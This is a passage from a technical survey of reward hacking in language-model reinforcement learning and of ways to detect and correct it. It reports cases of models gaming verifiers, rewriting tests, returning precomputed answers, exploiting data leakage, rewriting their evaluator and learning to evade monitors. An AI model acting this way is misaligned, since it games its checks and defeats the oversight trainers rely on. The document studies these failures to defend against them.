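Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, because they trained two copies of the same model and changed only the verifier. The models had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". One verifier checked only whether the answer gave each train the right direction, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. The other verifier renamed the trains first, which made such a list fail but did not affect a real rule.

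Under the first verifier, the gap between the two checks began to widen at about step 250, according to Gupta and Joshi, and kept growing. Under the second verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

An error grows sooner when training finds it more easily. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for a known feature, such as particular words or self-praise, to an otherwise unchanged judge. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of high-scoring answers with the feature both passed set thresholds. Trainers who already suspect a particular shortcut could use the same rule to stop a run.

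Hacking began after 68 to 478 steps in six of the eight settings. It never began in the other two, probably because the policy hardly ever produced the rewarded feature. It began late for features that were less common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, such as self-praise, which took 460 and 478 steps. When a feature often accompanies good answers, training on real quality also makes it more common, which helps the policy find the bonus.

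Some errors are present from the start of training and don't become more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks whose original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. Zhang ran the rewarded programs through about 100 further tests per task. In the main model, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed these tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share was also flat in a second model and fell slightly in a third. Longer runs of 800 steps in two of the models showed no growth either, although one of these comparisons could easily have missed a modest rise.

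Training on the weak tests instead of the stricter ones raised the training score by 8.4 points but lowered accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The stricter tests, which supplied the labels, also had defects. On inspection, only about 48% of the main model's failures were real bugs, and most of the rest came from these defects.

A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so the reward doesn't directly favor wrong programs. The bugs also didn't come from a common method. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. By contrast, listing the trains is a single method that works on every problem and is easier than finding the rule, which fits Moya and colleagues' condition for when accepted errors become more common.

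| Study | Evaluator | Error over training |
|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | Checks only each train's direction | Grows from about step 250 |
| Helff and colleagues | Renames the trains first | Stays near zero |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | Weak rubric judge | Wrong new credits rise from 39% to 65% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | Strong rubric judge | Wrong new credits stay at 15–21% |
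| Yang and colleagues, medical | Weak rubric judge | Gap grows from 29 to 44 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Judge with an added bonus | Grows in six of eight settings |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Calibrated judge | Stays between −0.04 and −0.06 |
| Zhang | Weak program tests | Flat or slightly falling |

From their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. In one experiment they cite, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

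If the error stays flat during a short run, that is only weak evidence that it would stay flat in a longer one. Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run lasted 100 steps, and four of the six hacks in the added-bonus experiments began after step 100, though the models and training settings differed. Hacking attempts that fail early in training may also succeed later. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could rewrite their own evaluator. The first attempts failed and attempts became rare, but later ones succeeded, most readily when honest work seldom earned a reward.

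## Test whether the policy can tell where its score is wrong

The tests so far look for score errors that someone could predict from an answer's text or a list of its features. A policy may have more information than that, so the strictest test is whether anything in its internal state or outputs predicts the score error better than what the evaluator could see.

### The procedure

1. Audit a random sample of the policy's answers and calculate each score error. For each answer, also save the policy's reasoning, its activations (the numbers the network calculates as it reads and writes) and its reply when asked whether the answer is good.

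2. Split the prompts into two halves, so that no prompt has answers in both.

3. On the first half, train a model to predict the score error from what the evaluator saw, such as the prompt, the answer and any log. If the evaluator also had something hidden from the policy, such as an answer key, leave it out. Otherwise, the model could combine facts that the policy never has together.

4. Train a second model in the same way, but add one kind of information from the policy.

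5. Compare the two models' average squared errors on the other half of the prompts. The reduction is the *gain*.

*Conditional probing* (2021) uses the same subtraction to measure what a network's representations contain. To keep the comparison fair, it gives the first model a block of zeros in place of the extra information, so both models have the same number of inputs.

In the earlier example of factual questions, worked-out answers scored 0.2 too low on average and guesses 0.2 too high, and the evaluator could not tell them apart. A model given only the text can do no better than predict an error of zero, which gives an average squared error of 0.21. Telling the model whether the policy guessed lowers this to 0.17. The square root of this 0.04 gain, 0.2, is the typical size of the error the policy can predict. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 130 labels in the second half would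 give an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

Trainers should make the first model as strong as is practical. Otherwise, a gain may mean only that the evaluator failed to work something out from what it saw, not that it lacked information.

### The same test for doctors

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, asked whether doctors know anything that an algorithm's inputs leave out. They studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, for example, but a doctor can ask about that.

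The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge. If the doctors know nothing beyond the nine facts, the swapped decisions should fit what later happened to the patients about as well as the real ones. The test repeats the swapping 1,000 times and counts how often the swapped decisions fit at least as well as the real ones.

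Among 1,000 identical pairs, a swap would have made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. In the rest it would have made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra information, each of those 44 swaps would be equally likely to help or hurt, and a split at least this lopsided in the doctors' favour would happen about once in 18 billion tries.

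Yet the doctors were less accurate than the risk score. Their decisions were right for 55% of patients, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. This is partly because the doctors were cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed admission, whereas the rule would have admitted 73%. A policy could likewise judge its answers poorly overall and still have information that its evaluator lacks.

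To run this test on a policy, trainers would pair answers that look the same to the evaluator and ask the policy how confident it is in each. They would then check whether swapping the confidences within pairs makes them predict the audit results less accurately. But two long answers are almost never identical, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not scale well to inputs with many features. Trainers could match answers on the score alone, but this would test whether the scores are calibrated given the policy's information, which is a stricter condition than being unbiased.

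Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replaced identical cases with groups in which no algorithm from a chosen collection can predict the outcome much better than chance. If a person's predictions still vary with the outcome inside such a group, they add something. Apart from a small allowance for how well the algorithms still do, a straight line fitted to those predictions reduces the average squared error by at least

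4 × (covariance of prediction and outcome)²

compared with any algorithm in the collection. In the example of guessed answers, the covariance between "the policy worked it out" and the true value is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.04, the same as the gain calculated above.

They applied this to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did no better than the algorithms. All eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung in the same 148 patients (29.6%), but within that group one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients who did not have one and recognised 84% of those who did.

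These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information, but they had extracted something from the images that the algorithms missed. The emergency doctors could talk to their patients. Both tests give a positive result, but better algorithms might close the first gap, while closing the second requires new inputs.

### Asking the policy

The easiest way to get extra information is to ask the policy. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for graphics chips. Instead, o3's program found and returned the correct result that the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled a step that the timing depended on. When METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. But on some other tasks, o3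 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted.

The scoring software had no access to o3's "no", which could have helped predict the scoring error. But ten replies about one plan do not show how often o3 would say "no" about an honest program. The "no" would also help less if the evaluator read the code, because o3 described the trick openly in its comments. In the flagged cases METR examined, o3's private reasoning closely resembled what the model said in its output.

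A model's private reasoning can add more information when its output is less open. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests more agents for awareness. In its tasks, an agent builds a prediction model and tries to improve the model's score on a public test. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up much of the answer. The drop in score on a hidden test without this overlap shows how inflated the public score is. On the classification task, the median drop was 25 percentage points for runs that judges labelled as hacking and 0.5 for the others.

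Another judge read the hacking runs for signs that the agent had noticed the shortcut. It found them in every run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 88.4% of those by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but found none in 47.1% of Kimi K2.5's 34 runs. An agent can notice a shortcut without recognising that the score is wrong. DeepSeek described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Because the judge read only hacking runs, the figures cannot show how well awareness separates hacking from honest work.

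The wording of the question matters too, because training can change how a model judges an action without changing what it knows about the action. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that a Llama model given extra training on synthetic documents rated reward hacks more favourably than the original model did, whether the researchers presented the hacks as its own or as another model's. A factual question, such as "Did you run the tests?", is probably safer than asking whether the work was acceptable.

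Even a factual report may add nothing if it repeats the answer. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a self-report that the model had to fill in while writing its answer, and found that the report mirrored the answer.

### Training the policy to report

Developers can also reward a model for reporting accurately on its own answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model doesn't lose reward by admitting a violation.

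In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the counts were wrong. It then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement. An evaluator that trusted the labels would have scored the letter too high, and the confession predicted this error.

Across tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a percentage of all answers, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how common violations were. It would be 8.8% if half of the answers broke an instruction, and 44% if a tenth did.

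OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. This comes close to showing directly that a policy can tell where its score is wrong. However, a stronger evaluator supplied the true verdicts, so a better judge could have caught at least some of the errors by reading the same answers.

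OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened is usually easier than inventing a false account that satisfies the judge. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that this may not hold when the model says "this is fine". An admission points to a flaw that the judge can look for, but checking a report that there is no flaw can be as hard as checking the answer itself. Confessions are therefore most informative when they admit something. OpenAI found that most of the violations that confessions missed came from real confusion, which a policy could not have reported.

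Confession training also changes the parameters that produce the main answers, so trainers may be testing a slightly different policy from the one they started with. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the reporting behaviour in a separate set of parameters and switching them off while the model writes its main answer.

### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needs

Trainers can sometimes learn what a policy knows without asking it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a shortcut takes less work than the intended task. Its method, TRACE, cuts off the policy's written reasoning at various points and makes it answer immediately. It then plots the average score of these early answers against the share of the reasoning kept and takes the area under the curve.

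Suppose a policy has read the answer in the prompt and gets full marks from the 10% point onwards, so the area is about 0.9. A policy that has to work the answer out might average 0.1 until the 80% point and 1 after that, for an area of 0.28. TRACE flags an answer if its area is above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with planted shortcuts. Some mathematics prompts gave the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and some verifiers accepted any negative number. They identified hacks by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one, or removing the flaw from the verifier, and then checking whether the policy still succeeded.

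A detector's F1 score is 1 if it flags every hack and nothing else. For a 3-billion-parameter model with disguised answers, TRACE's F1 score came close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with a planted solution, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a hint.

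The reader had trouble detecting the shortcut because the policy wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention it. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the hint as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The policy took longer to learn the shortcut, but the larger reader could now detect it because the policy wrote out the calculation.

TRACE is less useful when honest answers also need little written reasoning, as with easy problems or multiple-choice questions. If the original policy already used shortcuts, the threshold will be too high. The planted shortcuts were also simpler than most real ones.

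### Reading the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes learned to distinguish a version of each model trained on reward hacks from one trained on ordinary instructions. On versions trained at least partly on hacks, the probes had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.96.

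The ground truth was GPT-4o's verdict on the finished answers. Even a probe that matched it perfectly would detect only what GPT-4o can already find by reading the answers, so these scores do not measure a gain over GPT-4o.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer by comparing several sources of information on the same programs. They collected 173,561 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B, using prompts that allowed shortcuts such as rewriting the tests. Without such prompts, shortcuts appeared in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. They measured a detector's accuracy as the chance that it ranks an attempt with a shortcut above an attempt at the same problem without one. Guessing would score 0.5.

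A detector that used simple features of the final files scored 0.985. Adding the model's activations from when it wrote the code raised this to 0.997. But a probe on the same model's activations as it reread the finished files scored 0.998. Nearly all the information was therefore in the files, and the activations raised the score because they captured more of it than the simple features did.

A shortcut also doesn't always produce a score error, because the program can still be correct or can fail the visible tests anyway. Jiang and colleagues therefore also trained detectors to flag a shortcut only when the program passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The table gives the results for problems where the model could edit the tests.

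| The detector reads | All shortcuts | Shortcuts that earned a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.833 |
| Activations while writing the code | 0.981 | 0.968 |
| Activations while rereading the files | 0.998 | 0.927 |

In the right-hand column, activations from writing the code did better than both alternatives, which may mean that they contained information the files did not. The evidence is weak, because there were only 333 such shortcuts, and 80% of them were on three problems. Part of the detectors' accuracy may also have come from predicting which programs would pass the visible tests, which the evaluator already knows. A cleaner test would compare only programs that passed the visible tests.

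### Interpreting the result

A gain on fresh audited answers shows that the scores are biased given the added information. If the policy can act on that information, the condition fails. Having a stronger model reread the evaluator's inputs, as Jiang and colleagues did, helps show whether the evaluator needs more information or more skill.

Some of these errors do no harm in training. For instance, activations that show a prompt is hard may predict an error shared by all answers to that prompt, which GRPO cancels out. Trainers can check for this by subtracting each prompt's average error before fitting the two models.

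Finding information in a network does not show that the policy uses it. A probe may detect that a model recognised a story's source even if that recognition didn't affect what the model wrote. To test whether the policy uses the information, trainers have to change it, as Wang and colleagues did with the wrong hints. If the answer changes with the hint, the policy was relying on the hint. Unused information still matters, because later training may teach the policy to act on it.

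The absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because the predictor may be too weak or may not suit the task. When Jiang and colleagues tried two of their probes in a different programming environment without retraining them, the one that had done better in the original environment scored 0.634 and the other scored 0.917. Anyone who had tried only the lower-scoring probe would have concluded that the activations contained little useful information.

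Self-reports can also fail because a policy withholds information or acts on information it cannot describe. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. Even small models soon chose correctly, but signs that a model could accurately report those preferences appeared only at 32 billion parameters.

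Trainers can check their method by planting a fact that the policy certainly uses, such as a disguised answer, and seeing whether the test detects it. They should also report the smallest error that their sample could have revealed. In the example of guessed answers, detecting a predictable error of 0.2 would take about 130 labels in the second half, and detecting an error of 0.05 would take about 2,600.

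## Correct the scores by statistical means

When an audit finds a predictable error in an evaluator's scores, trainers can adjust the scores to cancel it and may not need to show the evaluator anything new. They can apply a formula to the scores, combine them with other evaluators' scores, or subtract a penalty. These adjustments can remove an error that depends on something the trainers measure, but they cannot supply facts the evaluator never saw, such as the source of a copied story.

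### Known error rates

Suppose a verifier scores each answer 0 or 1. It accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the *false-positive rate*, and rejects a right one with probability b, the *false-negative rate*. If these rates are the same for all answers, wrong answers score a on average and right ones score 1 − b. The corrected score

(B − a) / (1 − a − b)

then averages 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, so it is unbiased. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets about 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14.

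However, constant error rates don't change which answer scores best on average, as long as 1 − a − b is positive. This number, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses to summarise a verifier's random errors, is the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers before correction. The correction only widens that gap to 1. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes one such correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Ordinary GRPO cancels even that change, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

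The stretching can still matter if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Maximising (1 − a − b)U − β·KL gives the same policy as maximising U with a penalty of β/(1 − a − b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the penalty is effectively more than three times as strong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proved that random errors therefore lower the final accuracy when β is fixed. More computation may not make up for this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the scores of two small models and found that the accuracy loss persisted even with many more answers per prompt.

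With those error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 62.2% to 68.3%, compared with 74.3% under perfect scores. With real reward models, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points. Some of these gains may be due to the set-up, which left out a standard limit on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the limit raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

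Chance also affected the results. Under ordinary GRPO, the simple correction should change nothing, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% in one comparison. A second version, which also adjusts the standard deviation, gained less than 3 points over no correction with either reward model.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The "backward" correction makes the score unbiased and needs both error rates. The "forward" correction reweights the updates so that their expected direction is right, and needs only the false-negative rate. Trainers can estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised a benchmark score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier wrongly rejected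 answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

#### When the rates depend on the answer

Suppose that a = 0.1 and b = 0 overall, but the verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer 90% of the time. After the correction, that kind still earns

(0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.89

on average instead of 0. The correction has lowered its score by only 0.01, and the policy has almost as much reason as before to produce it.

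Training can also change the rates. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they were close enough to the right number. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. At that point 1 − a − b is close to zero, and no rescaling can recover the difference between right and wrong answers.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested the forward correction on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. Each wrong key was a mistake the model had made before training. On such a problem, the verifier always accepts that mistake and always rejects the right answer, whatever the average error rates are. With half of the keys wrong, the correction brought no consistent gain, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true average rates. All the methods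 they tried ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct keys.

The main drawback is that estimating the rates requires labelled examples. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500, enough to guarantee an estimate of 1 − a − b to within 18–24%. They made the wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones, and such errors may be easier for a reward model to detect than a policy's own mistakes.

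The correction also magnifies random noise as much as it magnifies the signal. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public code tests caught 82–91% of wrong programs, but a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones. For that model, 1 − a − b is at most 0.13, so the correction would multiply both signal and noise by at least 7.

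Trainers can check whether the correction still applies by auditing new answers and estimating the error rates separately for each kind of answer. If the rates differ between kinds, or the false-positive rate is rising, the correction no longer applies.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each score with the average true value of the audited answers that received it. If audited answers scoring 0.9 have an average true value of 0.7, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.7. This removes errors that depend only on the score. It usually keeps the scores in the same order, and when it does, best-of-n still picks the same answer.

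It would do nothing for the 1,000 programs in the earlier example, whose scores were already calibrated overall but far too high for the programs that special-cased the tests. Multicalibration algorithms look for such groups and correct them:

1. Among answers with similar scores, find a group whose average error exceeds a chosen limit.
2. Subtract that error from the scores of everything in the group.
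3. Repeat until no group exceeds the limit.

This lowers the scores of programs that special-case the tests to 0.10 and raises the scores of the others to 0.85. When groups overlap, correcting one group's scores can change another's. Suppose long answers and confident answers both tend to score too high, and the three kinds of answer in the table are equally common.

| Kind of answer | Error at first | After correcting long answers | After correcting confident answers |
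|---|---|---|---|
| Long and confident | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Long only | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Confident only | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The scores of long answers are now 0.05 too low on average, so the algorithm has to correct them again. In this example, each correction is half the size of the one before.

The loop has to end, because removing an average error of d from a share s of the answers lowers the average squared error by sd². If the limit on average error is 0.05 and each group contains at least 2% of the answers, each correction lowers the average squared error by at least 0.00005. The squared error starts at no more than 1 if scores and true values are between 0 and 1, so the loop makes at most 20,000 corrections.

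*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses on hundreds of models. It doesn't need a list of groups. Users choose features, and the algorithm fits a series of small decision trees to find combinations of features where the predictions are still wrong. The current prediction is one of the features, so the trees can also find errors that occur only at certain scores. The algorithm then starts another round with the corrected predictions, and stops when a round no longer helps on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

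In live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method for 24 of 27 models. On another platform with more than 120 models, it reduced the expected calibration error for 86% of them.

Those models are used to make predictions, not to train a policy. A policy trained on the corrected scores will move towards whatever they still overrate, including combinations of features that were too rare in the labelled sample for the trees to detect. It can also exploit anything missing from the features, such as the padding in the earlier example of long answers.

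Retraining an evaluator on its known mistakes has a similar weakness. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained judges on meaningless strings that the judges had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred in training. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

Multicalibration needs labels from every group it corrects, and new labels as the policy changes. If a new model can predict the score error on recently audited answers, the correction has stopped working, and trainers should rerun the loop with the new labels.

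### Several evaluators

Averaging the scores of several judges is another common repair, and it can work without any labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse which errors it removes. Suppose each judge's error on an answer is c + u, where c is the same for all the judges and u is specific to that judge. If these parts are independent, the average of m judges has an error with variance

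Var(c) + Var(u)/m.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If none of the judges has read the source of a copied story, they may all overrate the story by a similar amount, and averaging their scores would not remove that error.

If ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, m equally accurate judges are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four judges were worth about 1.5. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth about two.

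This also explains why judges can agree and still be wrong. The expected spread of their scores on an answer depends on Var(u) but not on c. If five judges all score an answer 0.8, it may be worth 0.8, or it may be worth 0.5 and all five overrate it by 0.3. Afrin and Shihab proved that trainers cannot distinguish these cases from the scores alone, so they need some outside evidence of quality.

A noisy reference for quality is also a problem, because its mistakes look like errors that all the judges share. Two references with independent mistakes would solve this, but they may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

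#### What a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also put a limit on the damage from best-of-n sampling. Assume that the errors average zero and that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The score of the chosen answer is then too high by at most

√(2v ln n)

on average, and its true value falls short of the best answer's by at most twice this amount. The next table assumes that each judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.1.

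| Judges | Largest average overstatement, 16 answers | Largest average overstatement, 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Four, worth 1.5 independent judges | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Four independent judges | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The guarantee also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given all the information the search has received. This assumption fails when a policy has learned a shared error.

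In one experiment, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. Keeping the answer with the highest average score gave a right answer for 10.0% of the problems. This was 2.8 points better than using single judges, and the average overstated quality much less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges was clearly better than the plain average. About 37% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 32, so the judges missed a right answer on most of the problems that had one. Because the model solved few problems, the experiment is a weak test of small differences.

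The drawback of averaging is that every judge has to score every answer. To check whether averaging still works, trainers should audit answers that all the judges rate highly. If the true value of these answers falls during training, the policy has probably learned to exploit an error that the judges share.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Instead of averaging, trainers can lower a score when the evaluators disagree. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it 0. The mean is 0.8, and the most cautious rule would use the minimum, 0. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both are extreme cases of one formula:

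−β log(average of exp(−score/β)).

A smaller β makes the result more cautious. In this example, the result is 0.70 when β = 1 and 0.16 when β = 0.1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to the mean minus variance/(2β), which is close to a rule that trainers already used. The simpler formula can be badly wrong for other distributions. With β = 0.05, it gives this answer a score of −0.8, although none of the ten models scored it below 0.

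A single reward model can also output an estimate of its uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one to give a range for each answer, and used held-out data to adjust the ranges so that they contain the true reward as often as intended. Their version of GRPO gives less weight to answers with wide ranges. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip, and a good answer scores 8 while a long, repetitive one scores 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66. Pan and colleagues report that their method reduced reward hacking on three sets of preference data.

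These penalties remove errors only where the evaluator shows some uncertainty. They also introduce a predictable error, because they lower the scores of good answers that are unusual. The guarantee behind Pan and colleagues' ranges assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as the policy changes. Trainers can audit answers with narrow ranges to check whether the true values still fall inside those ranges as often as they should.

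### Penalties for distance

If training finds the best policy under the KL penalty, the probability of each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(B(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model's probability. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is of a kind that scores 0.5 too high, and that all answers have the same true value.

| β | exp(0.5/β) | Final share of overrated answers |
|---|---|---|
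| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% |

The penalty leaves the error in place but limits how much it can change the policy. It limits real improvement in the same way. If the rare answers were truly worth 0.5 more than the others, their final shares would be the same as those in the table.

The penalty may not limit the damage if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence with no gain in true value.

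Suppose one in a trillion of the starting model's answers scores at least a million points too high. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand gains about 1,000 points on average, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would allow an average gain of at most 0.2.

Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. Scores confined to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, cannot have heavy tails. If scores have no fixed range, trainers should audit the highest ones, because a low KL divergence does not show that the policy has avoided extreme errors.

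### Penalties from a monitor

A *monitor* checks answers for signs of reward hacking, and trainers can penalise the answers it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Their main task was a set of programming problems where the model could redefine the function that tested its code. They ran each condition ten times, with 400 steps per run.

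One monitor was a probe on the model's activations, and another was a much larger language model that judged the finished answers. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and making 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong at random.

Most runs with penalties from the probe or the judge still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The policy could learn which hacks the real monitors missed, but it could not predict the simulated monitors' random mistakes. Wong and colleagues estimate that, under the 90% monitor, the average reward was about 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so honest attempts were better rewarded even though the monitor missed one hack in ten.

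This is close to a direct test of whether predictable errors do more harm than random ones. The real monitors also became less accurate as the policy adapted. In runs with the judge, 29% of hacks came with a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. In runs with the probe, the model first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Its activations later shifted, which lowered the probe's readings further.

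Wong and colleagues then trained a new probe on hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model did not learn to hack and its activations did not shift. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as under the original probe.

Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but were also more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. Adding easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor, perhaps because honest attempts then earned more reward. Wong and colleagues used these findings to design monitors for medical advice and short biographies, and some of these monitors held hacking at the level it had before training.

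Monitors take extra computation and sometimes penalise honest answers. In these experiments, the real monitors' thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of honest answers in a validation set. Fewer alarms could mean that the policy is hacking less or that it has learned to evade the monitor. To find out which, trainers have to audit answers the monitor did not flag.

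## Give the evaluator the policy's information

The evaluator has to find out where a copied story came from to score it correctly. No statistical correction can provide that information, but the policy could report it, trainers could read it from a model's activations, or another model could supply it in a debate or a market.

### Paying the policy to explain

In 2016, Christiano considered rewarding the policy for explaining its answers. The policy gives an explanation z along with its answer y, and receives

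B(x, y, z) + λ · (informativeness of z),

where the evaluator sets the score B after reading both, and λ sets the size of the bonus. One simple measure of informativeness is how far the explanation moves the score.

Suppose an original story is worth 0.6 and a copied one 0.2. The evaluator gives the original 0.6. If it doesn't know the copy's source, it gives the copy 0.7 because the copy is better written. If it knows the source, it gives the copy 0.2. Naming the source therefore lowers the copy's score by 0.5.

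| The policy | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and hides the source | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Copies and names the source | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| Writes an original story | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the small bonus, the policy hides the source, and with the large one, it copies so that it has something to disclose. No value in between works either, because the policy names the source only if that earns more reward than hiding it, and hiding it already earns more than being original.

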